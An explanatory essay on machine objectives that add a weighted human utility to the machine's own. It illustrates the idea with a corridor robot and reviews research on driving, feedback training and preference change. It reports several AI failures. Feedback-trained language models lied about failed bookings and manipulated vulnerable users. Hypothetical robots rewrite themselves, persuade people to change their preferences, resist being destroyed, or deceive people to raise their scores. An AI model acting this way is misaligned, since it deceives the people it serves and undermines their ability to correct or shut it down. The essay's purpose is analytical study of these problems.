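# Human utility as an input to a machine's objective: ethical and interpretive limits

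## A machine objective that includes a human's utility

Some machines choose what to do by maximising a weighted sum of two numbers, one scoring how well things go for the machine and the other how well they go for a human. Researchers have used such sums in simulated cars that merge onto a highway or meet a pedestrian, and in software agents that share tools in a toy workshop. The motive is usually practical. A delivery robot built only to maximise speed will hit a person if that is quicker than going around her, and the obvious fix is to add a number for the person. It is less clear what that number represents or how much it protects her, and those questions belong to ethics and welfare economics as much as to robotics.

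### Utility, expected utility and the sum

A utility is a number someone assigns to an outcome, with higher numbers meaning better outcomes by some stated standard, such as a person's preferences, her comfort, or how quickly a parcel arrives. A cost is a negative utility. An objective is the quantity that a machine's designers build it to maximise. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Stuart Russell (2022) uses the term "standard model" for the arrangement in which people specify an objective and the machine optimises it. He points out that other fields share this model, since control theorists minimise costs and economists maximise utility, welfare or profit.

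A machine seldom knows for certain what its actions will lead to. The usual way to handle this uncertainty is to calculate expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Daniel Bernoulli contributed a key part of this idea in 1738, when he measured value by an inner quantity he called utility instead of by money. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the idea an axiomatic foundation.

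Their theorem concerns choices between gambles. Take a person who can rank any two gambles and whose rankings never run in a circle. Suppose also that, for her, some odds could offset any outcome, however good or bad, and that mixing the same third gamble into both options never changes which she prefers. Then each outcome can be given a number, its utility, so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The theorem does not fix the zero or the unit of these numbers, which are arbitrary in the same way as those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

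The combined objective is

S = w_M·u_M + w_H·u_H

where u_M is the machine's utility, u_H is the human's, and the two weights, w_M and w_H, say how much each utility counts. The two products are the machine's term and the human's term. To reach a decision, the machine's planning program lists the available actions, predicts what each would lead to, works out S (or expected S, if the prediction is uncertain) and picks the action with the highest figure.

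Doubling both weights changes no decision, so only their ratio matters. As long as w_M is above zero, a designer can fix it at 1 and adjust only w_H. The ratio is then a fixed rate of exchange. With w_H at 2, a two-point gain for the machine offsets each point the human loses, whether it is the first or the hundredth. A large enough gain for the machine can therefore offset any loss to the human.

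### A robot in a corridor

A small example shows how the weights affect S. A delivery robot meets a person on crutches at a corridor door. It can push past her, wait, or hold the door. The table gives the two utilities for each option and the value of S at three settings of w_H, with w_M fixed at 1.

| Option | u_M | u_H | S if w_H = 0 | S if w_H = 1 | S if w_H = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push past | 10 | −4 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
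| Wait | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Hold the door | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

The person's utility would be 0 if the robot had not been there. Compared with that, pushing past leaves her worse off, waiting makes no difference, and holding the door leaves her better off. If her figures are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, they also describe how she would choose between gambles. She would be indifferent between an empty corridor and a lottery with a 4/7 chance of a held door and a 3/7 chance of a shove, because the lottery's expected utility is 4/7 × 3 − 3/7 × 4 = 0.

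Pushing past scores 10 − 4w_H, and holding the door scores 2 + 3w_H. The two scores are equal when w_H is 8/7, or about 1.14. The robot pushes past below that weight and holds the door above it. Waiting never scores highest, because it beats pushing past only when w_H is above 1.5 and beats holding the door only when w_H is below 2/3.

In the column for w_H = 1, the robot counts the person's points exactly as it counts its own, and it still pushes past a person on crutches. For the robot to hold the door, the designer has to give her points somewhat more weight than the robot's.

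When the robot may fail to help, the person's utility needs a higher weight, w_H, for the robot to try. Suppose the robot's arm catches the door only half the time, and a miss has the same result as waiting. Trying to hold the door then has an expected utility of 3 for the machine (halfway between 2 and 4) and 1.5 for the person (halfway between 3 and 0). The robot makes the attempt only when w_H is above 14/11, about 1.27.

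### The sum in machine learning and driving research

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a number it receives after each step. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add other parties' rewards to the program's own. Their agent acts alone until its task ends, and then others act in the environment it leaves. At every step the agent receives its own reward multiplied by a weight, α₁. On the last step it also receives a second weight, α₂, multiplied by the future reward that others can expect from there, discounted for delay. The paper calls these weights "caring coefficients". With α₁ at 1 and α₂ at 0, the agent is oblivious to everyone else, and with α₁ at 0 it ignores its own reward. Between these settings, the agent in their experiments went from doing small favours to making large sacrifices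 as α₂ rose. A corridor robot trained this way would finish its trip and then receive α₂ times the future reward the person could expect, given how the robot had left the door.

The agent works from a probability distribution over value functions, which are rules that score how good a given state of the world is for somebody, so it does not need to know who the others are. Much of the difficulty then lies in obtaining that distribution, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues say they have not shown how to obtain a realistic one. They also note that different agents may gain rewards on very different scales, and that coefficients to correct for this may be hard to find.

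Because the human's term is added only on the last step, an agent that expects a bad score from it can sometimes do better by never finishing. A robot might linger in a corridor to avoid the penalty for its behaviour, even though the objective was meant to make it considerate. This problem comes from where the designer put the human's term, whatever its weight. The paper proves that the best policy always finishes if the agent is penalised for every step, future rewards count as much as immediate ones, and at least one policy is certain to finish.

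Driving research writes the weights as an angle. Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how a person prefers to divide rewards between herself and someone else. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, built it into a model of drivers in which each one maximises

cos φ × (reward to self) + sin φ × (reward to other).

At φ = 0° the driver is egoistic, since the cosine is 1 and the sine is 0. At 45° the two weights are equal, at about 0.71 each, and the driver is "prosocial". At 90° the driver is altruistic, and only the other party counts. At −45° the driver is competitive and treats the other's gain as a loss. In the corridor example, w_H/w_M is the tangent of φ, so a prosocial robot at 45° still pushes past. The robot switches to holding the door at about 48.8°, where the tangent is 8/7.

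Schwarting and colleagues use the angle in two ways, the first of which is to predict what human drivers will do. Their program computes the path a driver would take at each of several angles and keeps the angle whose path best matches the real one. They tested this on 92 merges recorded on a US highway. Compared with a model that treated each driver in isolation, assuming that everyone was egoistic cut the error in predicted position by about 5%. Using the best fixed angle cut it by about 18%, and re-estimating the angle as the drivers moved cut it by about 25%. So drivers do behave as if they gave one another some weight.

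The other job is to set the car's own conduct. The 25% doesn't help with this, because how much weight human drivers give each other does not settle how much a car ought to give them. The paper suggests that a user could choose the car's angle, or that the angle could change with the situation, such as becoming more competitive during a merge. That would make the car blend in, but not necessarily treat the other driver well.

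Later work has mostly been about the car's conduct. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (Crosato, Shum and colleagues, 2022) describes the simulation most similar to the corridor, in which a car meets a single pedestrian who may want to cross. The researchers trained versions of the car at angles between 0° and 90°, which produced driving styles ranging from aggressive to prosocial, including cars that stopped short to let the pedestrian go first. The pedestrian was also a program, so the "human's" utility in the sum was the designers' own account of what a pedestrian wants.

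In *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) let the second term cover several other vehicles and searched for the best angle, which they found somewhere between selfish and selfless. To call one angle best, they needed a standard outside any single car's objective, so they used the safety and flow of the traffic as a whole. More recently, *Drive with SVO* (2026) also applied social value orientation to autonomous vehicles' decisions. Other researchers prefer a courtesy term, which penalises the car for inconvenience it causes but doesn't reward it for favours.

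Russell would remove the machine's term. In an assistance game, a human and a robot act in the same setting, and the robot's only objective is to maximise the human's payoff. This is the weighted sum with w_M = 0, so any positive w_H leads to the same choices. His reason is partly moral. He argues that people are entitled to pursue their own objectives but machines are not, and that the robot, unlike an employee, "has no interests of its own".

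The difficulty is now in learning u_H. In the basic version, the human knows her own payoff function and the robot does not. The robot starts with a probability for each payoff function she might have and updates these probabilities as it watches her. If a robot of this kind knew the corridor figures, it would ignore the 10 and hold the door. If it did not know them, it would have to allow that she might prefer to manage the door herself, and it would treat a shake of her head as evidence that she does.

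The robot's uncertainty matters only while it can still receive such evidence. Once it has nothing more to learn, it can average over the payoff functions that remain possible, and it behaves like an ordinary machine with a fixed objective. Until then, it has a reason to defer to the human. Russell reports that a robot unsure of the human's preferences has no incentive to stop her from switching it off, and may have an incentive to let her.

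Even with w_M set to zero, somebody is still waiting for the parcel. She is human too, so the corridor becomes a game with two people whose interests conflict. He lists how a machine should decide in such cases as an open problem.

### Sympathy as a coefficient

The economist Francis Edgeworth (1881) wrote down this objective in a footnote to *Mathematical Psychics*. He was studying bargaining between two parties, and in the footnote he dropped the assumption that they care only about themselves. A party whose own utility is P would then, in a calm moment, maximise P + λΠ, where Π is the other party's utility and λ is a "coefficient of effective sympathy". This is S with w_M = 1 and w_H = λ. The other party has its own coefficient, and as both coefficients grow, the range of bargains the two might settle on narrows towards the one with the greatest total utility.

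In an appendix, Edgeworth describes a person for whom a neighbour's happiness "counts for a fraction" of his own. The fraction shrinks as social distance grows. Edgeworth thought most people of his century were like this, between egoists and utilitarians.

His scale runs from zero to one, and the corridor robot pushes past at every value on it. He could treat one as the natural upper limit because he assumed that all pleasures could be measured in a common unit, the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice. A robot's delivery time cannot be measured in that unit, so his reason for stopping at one does not apply to the robot.

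Becker (1974), in *A Theory of Social Interactions*, let other people's characteristics enter a person's utility function and applied the idea to families, charity, envy and hatred. In the corridor's notation, envy and hatred would correspond to a negative w_H. By the time Povey (2014) wrote the survey in *The Limits to Altruism*, economists had a separate word, "felicity", for the part of a person's utility that comes from her own economic well-being. An altruist in these models maximises a weighted sum of her own felicity and other people's.

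The word "felicity" is useful because "the machine's utility" is ambiguous without it. A machine that maximises S has S as its utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, while u_M is only the felicity-like part. Povey excludes the relief of not feeling guilty from felicity, since otherwise every kind act would be selfish. A robot's designer similarly needs to keep any bonus for satisfied bystanders out of u_M, because adding w_H·u_H would otherwise count the utility of the person at the door twice.

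He also separates how an act looks from what motivates it, since behaviour that looks altruistic can be self-interested when kindness benefits the person who shows it. Similarly, a robot that holds a door may have a large w_H, or it may have a u_M that assigns a high value to holding doors.

The corridor calculation is easy because it assumes that the person's 3 and the robot's 2 are amounts of something and can be compared. Even John Harsanyi's well-known theorem in favour of weighted sums does not supply that comparison. If the figures are sound, a robot with equal weights still shoves a person on crutches, and no weight will make it simply wait, so it is unclear whether maximising S respects her or only trades her welfare against other gains. The robot's 10 must also represent a benefit to someone. It might be a company's earnings, the recipient's convenience or conceivably the welfare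 of the machine itself, and other people use the corridor too. Finally, S depends only on outcomes, so a robot that holds the door for her sake gets the same score as one that holds it for its own purposes and happens to let her through. She might reasonably want to know which of the two she has met.

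## What a human's utility measures, and how a machine can change it

In the corridor, the person on crutches gets 3 points for a held door and −4 for a shove. These points could measure her preferences, meaning what she chooses; her welfare, meaning how well her life goes for her; or her interests, meaning everything she has a claim to have protected or advanced. Her interests include her welfare and, on many views, her autonomy and rights.

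The three agree when someone holds a door for her. She would choose it, it makes her day a little easier, and nobody wrongs her by doing it. A designer who dealt only with such cases could use whichever of the three was easiest to measure.

### Choice, welfare and interests

Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families, following Derek Parfit's 1984 division. Hedonists hold that welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them.

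All three can diverge from choice when someone chooses on bad information. Suppose the person waves the robot on because she mistakes it for a narrow model that can pass without touching her, and it knocks a crutch away. A machine that infers utility from choices would conclude that she prefers being shoved to waiting. The hedonist can object that the shove hurt. The desire theorist can object that she wanted an undisturbed walk and chose the wrong means to it. Because of such cases, many desire theorists count only the desires a person would have if she knew the facts.

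Knowing the facts does not correct a preference that has adapted to deprivation. Someone whom robots have shoved for ten years may stop wanting anyone to hold a door for her, and may feel embarrassed when somebody does. She has no false beliefs about robots, she gets what she wants, and she may even be content. An objective list theorist can still say that her life lacks something, while a desire theorist has to explain why this desire should count for less than her others. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites feminist and critical race scholars who refuse to take such preferences at face value, because inequality has shaped what people want in work, care and obedience. The problem with an objective list is that somebody else writes it, and she may not care about what is on it.

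The economist Amartya Sen described a different gap in 1977. He used the word sympathy for cases where a stranger's pain upsets you, so relieving it makes you feel better too. This is what Edgeworth's coefficient measures. He used the word commitment for cases where you relieve the pain because you think you ought to, and expect to end up worse off than if you had walked on. The person in the corridor might wave the robot through, expecting to be shoved, because it is carrying insulin to a patient. Her choice is informed and nobody has worn her down, yet her welfare falls. A desire theory that counts every desire would have to count this as a benefit to her, which makes self-sacrifice almost impossible by definition. Desire theorists therefore often count only desires about one's own life and treat wishes about other people, kind or malicious, separately.

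Interests add a concern with how people are treated, which none of these theories of welfare has to include. Imagine that the robot picks the person up without asking, carries her through the doorway and sets her down unhurt, at the moment she would have arrived anyway. Many people would object to being handled without permission, even though the result was the same. Lying to her that a lift is broken, so that she takes a route she turns out to enjoy, is objectionable in the same way. If people have a claim to decide what happens to their own bodies, or not to be deceived, then how a result comes about matters as well as the result.

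A designer can partly accommodate this by assigning utilities to whole histories instead of end states, so that being carried scores lower than walking. But then somebody has to decide how much lower, and it isn't obvious that a person's claim to be asked first can be measured on the same scale as delivery time.

### Where machines get the number

The simplest way to specify a human's utility is for the designer to assume a cost function and write it in. Crosato and colleagues did this for the simulated pedestrian in their driving research. An assumed function is hard for the machine to tamper with, but it is only as accurate as the designer's guess about what a pedestrian minds.

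Another source is behaviour. Schwarting and colleagues inferred drivers' weights from their paths, and a social media company infers what people like from their clicks. Such inferences always need an assumption about how behaviour relates to preference, usually that people choose what they prefer. That assumption can be wrong, as the wave that invited the wide robot through shows.

Chatbot developers rely heavily on ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two replies and pick the better one, a program learns to predict their picks, and the developer trains the chatbot to score well with that program. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) lists what such comparisons leave out, including the reason for a preference and its strength. Strength matters a great deal in a weighted sum. The person would rank the corridor's three options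 in the same order if a shove lowered her utility by 40 points instead of 4, but the weight above which the robot stops pushing past her would drop from 1.14 to 0.15.

The same authors analysed 1,500 short written answers, from people in 75 countries, about how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and most other values came up in fewer than a quarter of answers. Among those who asked for truthfulness, some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion and some wanted unpopular views. Many people also distinguished what a model should do by default from what it should do on request, and a choice between two replies doesn't record any of these differences.

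Asking can also change the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than its death rate, although both figures give the same information. On their reading of the research, people often form a preference at the moment someone asks for it.

### When behaviour misleads

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested how well behaviour tracks what people say they want. Twitter's ranking algorithm favoured tweets that it predicted a user would reply to, share or linger on. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users and had each install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets by accounts each user followed.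 Participants then read both sets shuffled together and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Comparing the two sets separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of whom the user chose to follow.

The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of the typical spread of scores) more anger and 0.24 more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. They also made readers feel worse about those opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations.

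When users rated how much they wanted the tweets, they rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher than the chronological one overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but lower for political tweets, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that ranking increased the time people spent on the site. Behaviour was therefore some evidence of what users wanted, but a designer who used time on the site as the measure of their utility would have concluded that the algorithm improved the selection of political tweets, when users' ratings showed the opposite.

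Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's twenty or so tweets by what the user said they wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People may well want a feed that favors their politics, which may or may not be good for them. A platform with millions of tweets to choose from might do better, since the pool in this study was small and the algorithm had picked half of it.

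A newer audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), found a wider gap. It compared the values that 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) said they held with the values expressed in posts. Users' values correlated moderately with those in posts from accounts they followed (0.30 on average), but negatively with those the algorithm promoted (−0.15). The researchers suspect that replies are the cause, because people mostly like and repost what they agree with but often reply to argue. In code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. The explanation is plausible but rests on few recorded replies, and the researchers say it still needs a causal test. The misalignment was also much stronger for Democrats, and in a replication it disappeared for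 Republicans.

Chatbots raise the same problem in more personal matters. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that training on immediate approval works for code and factual answers but fails people who ask about relationships or hard decisions, where what they want to hear often differs from what helps them. They want providers to offer an optional mode trained for long-term wellbeing, using later outcomes such as less regret, progress towards the user's goals and more accurate beliefs. To limit paternalism, they would let users choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge, a collaborator or a coach, and let them overrule it.

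Anderson and colleagues decline to choose between theories of welfare, which is sensible at the start, but the choice remains. A desire theorist might measure absence of regret, while accurate belief belongs on an objective list of goods. Some people regret learning the truth, so a program that scores both has to trade one against the other. They also acknowledge a technical difficulty. Outcomes that arrive weeks later are sparse and noisy, and training tends to follow the most plentiful signal, which is approval.

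An experiment with AI companionship shows how far measures of utility can diverge. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to befriend its users. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to use versions of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks. In the first session, users rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the colder ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet the friendlier versions produced more attachment, including more sadness when conversations ended, and a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

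A designer who took first impressions as the human's utility would choose the friendly version, and one who took the desire to return would choose it with more confidence. A designer who measured health would see no reason to choose it. The trial also shows that the model partly caused the wish to return, a problem that better measurement cannot fix.

### A utility the machine can raise by persuasion

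Suppose the corridor robot can speak and w_H is 1.2. Of its original options, holding the door scores 2 + 1.2 × 3 = 5.6, pushing past scores 5.2 and waiting scores 4, so it holds the door. But if it can talk the person into enjoying being pushed past, so that her utility for that option becomes +5, pushing past scores 10 + 1.2 × 5 = 16.

Giving her utility more weight makes this worse, because the persuasive robot's lead over the helpful one is 8 + 2w_H, which grows with w_H. Removing the machine's term, as Russell proposes, does not help if the robot counts whatever she will want afterwards, because her utility is still 5 with the persuasive robot and 3 with the helpful one.

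In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard describes noticing, while designing an agent to maximise the average of people's values, that it would have a motive to make those values easier to satisfy. Wei Dai, in *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, traces the worry to a 2007 question on a utilitarian web forum: if the aim is to make the world and people's preferences match, wouldn't it be easier to change the preferences?

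Training experiments with language models have produced something close to this. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) further trained a small model that already had safety training, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals from simulated users. Within a few rounds, the model had learned to exploit these users. When a flight booking failed, it told the user that the booking had succeeded, since the user couldn't see the error. It encouraged users who were tempted by drugs or theft, because those users rewarded encouragement. When a user was undecided about something harmful, such as trying a first cigarette, it learned to leave out the drawbacks, because in that scenario users who went ahead had a good time and gave better ratings.

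In the therapy scenario, the researchers also made only 2% of users responsive to manipulation and described those users as gullible or dependent in their background information. The model learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. Using another language model to filter bad conversations out of the training data helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no clear deterioration.

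Another language model simulated the users, and Williams and colleagues concede that the scenario with undecided users is unrealistic. The experiment cannot show how often real feedback would have this effect. The 2% result matters more, because it means that sound feedback from most users may not protect the few who give unsound feedback.

Flattery can also arise without user feedback. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by about 8 percentage points on ordinary questions, and by about 11 when the user stated a mistaken belief.

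### Four standards for a changed preference

If a machine can change what someone wants, its designer has to decide which of that person's preferences it should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this question. In its model, a person has a "cognitive state" that covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state θ has a reward function R_θ, which gives the scores she would assign to events while in that state. The machine's actions can change her state as well as the world. She may therefore score the same shove −4 before a conversation that changes her state and +5 after it.

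The table applies four standards to the corridor at w_H = 1.2, assuming that the persuaded person would still give 3 to a held door and 0 to a wait.

| Whose scores count | Her score if talked round and pushed | S for that option | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hers before the conversation | −4 | 5.2 | Holds the door (5.6) |
| Hers after the conversation | 5 | 16 | Talks her round and pushes past |
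| Those she would have had without the robot's influence | −4 | 5.2 | Holds the door (5.6) |
| Both selves, who must agree | −4 and 5 | Ruled out | Holds the door (5.6) |

Only the later preferences favour the persuasive robot, but each of the alternatives fails in other cases.

Hibbard's solution is for the agent to score the future by the values people hold when it starts work, so that it gains nothing by changing them. But the start is an arbitrary moment. If another robot tricked the person last week into scoring a shove at +5, this standard protects that score. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. It also blocks welcome changes. Once she no longer needs crutches, she may prefer to open doors herself, but the robot will keep serving the preference it recorded in the spring. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes the same point about society, arguing that systems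 tied to people's past preferences will fit their surroundings less and less.

Wei Dai shows that designing a robot to always serve the preferences people hold at the moment of decision is unstable. Such a robot can foresee that tomorrow it will follow different preferences, which is a loss by today's preferences. If it can rewrite itself, it will therefore make itself follow today's preferences permanently.

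A machine that acts on a person's earlier preferences can also have a motive to change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. If he became one, he would hate it. A machine that serves his initial ambition will urge him to become a poet and keep him one, even though he would then score every further day at −10.

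One reason to rely on later preferences is that people often understand an experience better once they have had it. Someone who has learned to love a difficult kind of music can judge the lessons better than she could beforehand. But later preferences are trustworthy only if the machine has not tampered with them. Carroll and colleagues argue that ordinary training on human feedback resembles judging by later preferences, because people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

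Scoring each moment by the preferences the person holds at that moment is a compromise, but it does not work much better. In the paper's main example, a system can turn a man, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob scores the first step at −100, but once converted he scores each further dose at +100. His total score is positive from the third step onwards, so a system that plans that far ahead will convert him.

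Judging the result by the preferences she would have had without the robot's influence avoids the trick in the corridor and some of the lock-in, since those preferences can change as she recovers. But they are harder to know, because someone has to estimate how her tastes would have developed if the robot had done nothing. They may also develop badly. Left alone, the woman whom robots have shoved for ten years will go on expecting shoves. A robot that treated her decently might lead her to expect better, but this standard would judge the result by the low expectations she would otherwise have kept.

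Kanwal and Tran argue that people form preferences through interaction with tools, media and institutions, so a machine has no neutral set of preferences to serve. What she would have wanted without the robot is still a meaningful standard, since one can ask what difference this particular robot made, as one asks of a drug. But their argument undermines the idea that the preferences she would have had without it carry special authority.

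The remaining option is to require the person's possible selves to agree. Carroll and colleagues call a policy "unambiguously desirable" if every self the person could become scores it at least as high as the machine doing nothing. Here, doing nothing means waiting, which scores 0. The earlier self scores the shove at −4, so this standard rules it out whatever the value of w_H, even if the robot persuades her to accept it. Both selves accept having the door held, so the robot may do that.

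This test makes the robot too cautious. Suppose the persuaded self would find held doors insulting and score them at −1. Holding the door then fails the test, and the robot can only wait. The persuaded self will exist only if the robot creates her, yet her objection can still prevent the robot from helping the person who is there now. Inaction is also the only option that passes in the conspiracy example.

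Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each one either permits bad influence or is too cautious to be practical. The same mathematics can describe both good and bad influence, which they give as a reason to doubt that a ninth standard would do better. For example, a robot physiotherapist might persuade a patient who hates her exercises (−4) to enjoy them (+5). Most people would welcome that persuasion, but the figures are the same as in the corridor example, so they don't capture what separates the two cases.

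One candidate is how the change came about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates legitimate changes in people's moral judgements, which a system should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. A change is legitimate if it happens because someone has thought through all the information, so a system has to know the mechanism behind a change to classify it. Kanwal and Tran want designers to regulate how preferences develop instead of satisfying the preferences people have at a given time. In their view, changes should be coherent, rest on sound information, stay within limits on manipulation and have the person's endorsement on reflection. They also distinguish layers of preference, from passing wants through goals and identity to lasting values. A taste for shoves would conflict with most people's deeper layers in a way that a taste for exercise generally would not.

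This seems the right place to look, but it brings back the problem of measurement, because a machine rewarded for reflective endorsement has an incentive to produce that endorsement too. Carroll and colleagues suggest a more modest addition, letting a person's reward function score the change in her preferences itself. The person in the corridor could then give a low score to being persuaded for the sake of a parcel, however pleasant she would find the shoves afterwards. Her score would reflect her interest in how her preferences form, provided that the robot consults her before it starts persuading her.

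### Maximising human power instead

Another response is to take her wants out of the objective altogether. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes that a machine should maximise people's power, meaning their ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. The machine would not try to learn anyone's actual goals, because these change and nobody can identify them with certainty from behaviour. The idea draws partly on Sen's capability approach, which judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be.

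Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, give a revised version. A goal is a set of states of the world that a person might want. For each possible goal g, the machine estimates C_g, the probability that she would attain it if she tried, reduced somewhat for delay. Her power is then

I = log₂ Σ C_g^ζ

where the sum runs over all the possible goals and ζ is a number above 1, for which they recommend 2. Someone who can be sure of attaining any one of k goals has log₂ k bits of power. Squaring the probabilities favours reliable options. A choice between two certain outcomes is worth one bit. A choice between two coin tosses, each with two outcomes of its own, is worth 4 × (½)² = 1 before taking the logarithm, which is zero bits.

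Suppose the person in the corridor has two possible goals, getting through the door and staying where she is, and that there is no reduction for delay. If the robot holds the door, she can be sure of achieving either goal, so she has one bit. If it waits, and she can manage the door on her own half the time, she has log₂ 1.25, or about 0.32 bits. If it knocks her down so that she can't reach the door, she has zero bits. Persuading her to enjoy the fall wouldn't change any of these figures, so a robot with this objective has no reason to try.

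When the machine adds up many people's power, it gives the most weight to the people who have the least. It also maximises only "softly", choosing higher-scoring actions more often instead of always choosing the highest-scoring one, because the measure has probably missed something.

Heitzig and Potham derive some attractive behaviour from this in simple models. The robot does not overwhelm people with options, because its model of them allows for mistakes. It also asks for confirmation. In one example, where people give the wrong command 10% of the time and delay does them little harm, the robot does best by asking once before obeying.

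Other results are less reassuring. For most settings of the model, the robot lets people pause it but prevents them from destroying it, because its destruction would permanently remove the help they rely on. A robot in Russell's assistance game has no such incentive while it is unsure of the human's preferences. The power-maximising robot might also gain more power than it gives, for example by doing research that only it can understand. It has no reason to change what people want, but it may have a reason to deceive them. If false beliefs about one another's behaviour would make people cooperate better, the robot might encourage those beliefs, because cooperation would help people attain their goals.

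Heitzig and Potham suggest that penalties could discourage such deception, and they call for independent attempts to break the whole approach. So far the evidence consists of proofs and toy situations. A real machine would also need a model of how people behave and a list of possible goals, and errors in either could make it wrongly calculate that it was empowering people.

A more basic difficulty is that having more power does not necessarily make a person better off. The formula gives every possible goal equal weight, so reaching the far side of the door counts no more than standing on a particular floor tile. A robot could increase the person's power by giving her access to a dozen places she will never want to go, while neglecting the one door she needs.

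Heitzig and Potham mention a compromise in which the machine gradually learns which goals she is likely to have and gives those more weight. This would serve her better at the door. But if the weights follow her goals as they change, talking her into wanting only what is easy to reach would raise the machine's score.

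## What the weights mean when a human and a machine are compared

A designer who has decided what the person's utility should measure, and has measured it without influencing her, still has to combine it with the machine's utility. In the corridor, whether w_H = 2 makes the person matter twice as much as the robot's delivery depends on what one point is worth to each party, and preferences alone do not settle that.

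### Scales without a fixed unit

Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities have no fixed unit or zero. Anyone can multiply all of a party's utilities by the same positive number, or add the same number to all of them, and the new figures will describe the same choices between gambles. The person's −4, 0 and 3 could become −40, 0 and 30, or 96, 100 and 103. The ratios between differences stay the same, so on every such scale the step from a shove to a wait is 4/3 as large as the step from a wait to a held door.

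Adding a constant to one party's scores doesn't change how a weighted sum ranks the options, because S rises equally for every option. Multiplying one party's scores by a constant can change the ranking. The table shows S at w_H = 2, first with the original scores and then with the machine's scores multiplied by ten.

| Option | S with the original scores | S with the machine's scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|
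| Push past | 10 − 8 = 2 | 100 − 8 = 92 |
| Wait | 4 + 0 = 4 | 40 + 0 = 40 |
| Hold the door | 2 + 6 = 8 | 20 + 6 = 26 |

The robot now pushes past, although both parties still rank the three options, and every gamble between them, exactly as before. The weight at which the robot starts holding the door has risen from 8/7 to 80/7 (about 11.4), or from 48.8° to 85° when expressed as the angle that driving researchers use. A robot set to 80°, close to the "altruistic" end, would therefore push past a person on crutches.

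### Robbins's problem

Economists met this difficulty long before anyone built such robots, because it also arises between two people. In 1932 Lionel Robbins wrote that "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people" (quoted in List 2002, *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*). Introspection gives each of us access only to our own mind. The chapter *Interpersonal comparisons of utility* (2012) opens with a milder statement by Robbins from 1938. He still made such comparisons, but thought they were more like judgements of value than of fact.

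John Harsanyi thought this greatly exaggerated the difficulty. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008), he imagines having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wondering which friend would enjoy it most. He has to compare how much each friend would gain, which is a comparison of differences, but not how happy they are overall, which would be a comparison of levels. A weighted sum also needs only differences. The designer has to know how the person's 7-point step from a shove to a held door compares with the robot's 8-point step from holding the door to pushing past, but not which of them is better off.

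Harsanyi explains how we make such comparisons by appealing to a shared psychology. People differ in upbringing, genes and experience, but he supposes that the same psychological laws determine how much satisfaction anyone gets, given their characteristics and circumstances. If we knew these laws, we could work out anybody's utility. We know them badly and so make mistakes, especially about people from very different backgrounds, but a judgement can be mistaken and still be meaningful. He allows that we may be unable to settle some cases. If a group claims to get great joy from an esoteric kind of abstract art that he doesn't enjoy, he may have no way to tell whether they are deceiving themselves.

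List concedes more to Robbins, arguing that even very good evidence about behaviour fits several rival ways of assigning utilities to people. But the philosopher W. V. Quine argued that evidence about speakers likewise fits several rival translations of their language, and translators can still work because long-standing conventions pick out one scheme. Utilities could be compared in a similar way if people agreed to treat an observable sign as a fixed indicator of utility. The comparison would then rest partly on a non-arbitrary convention.

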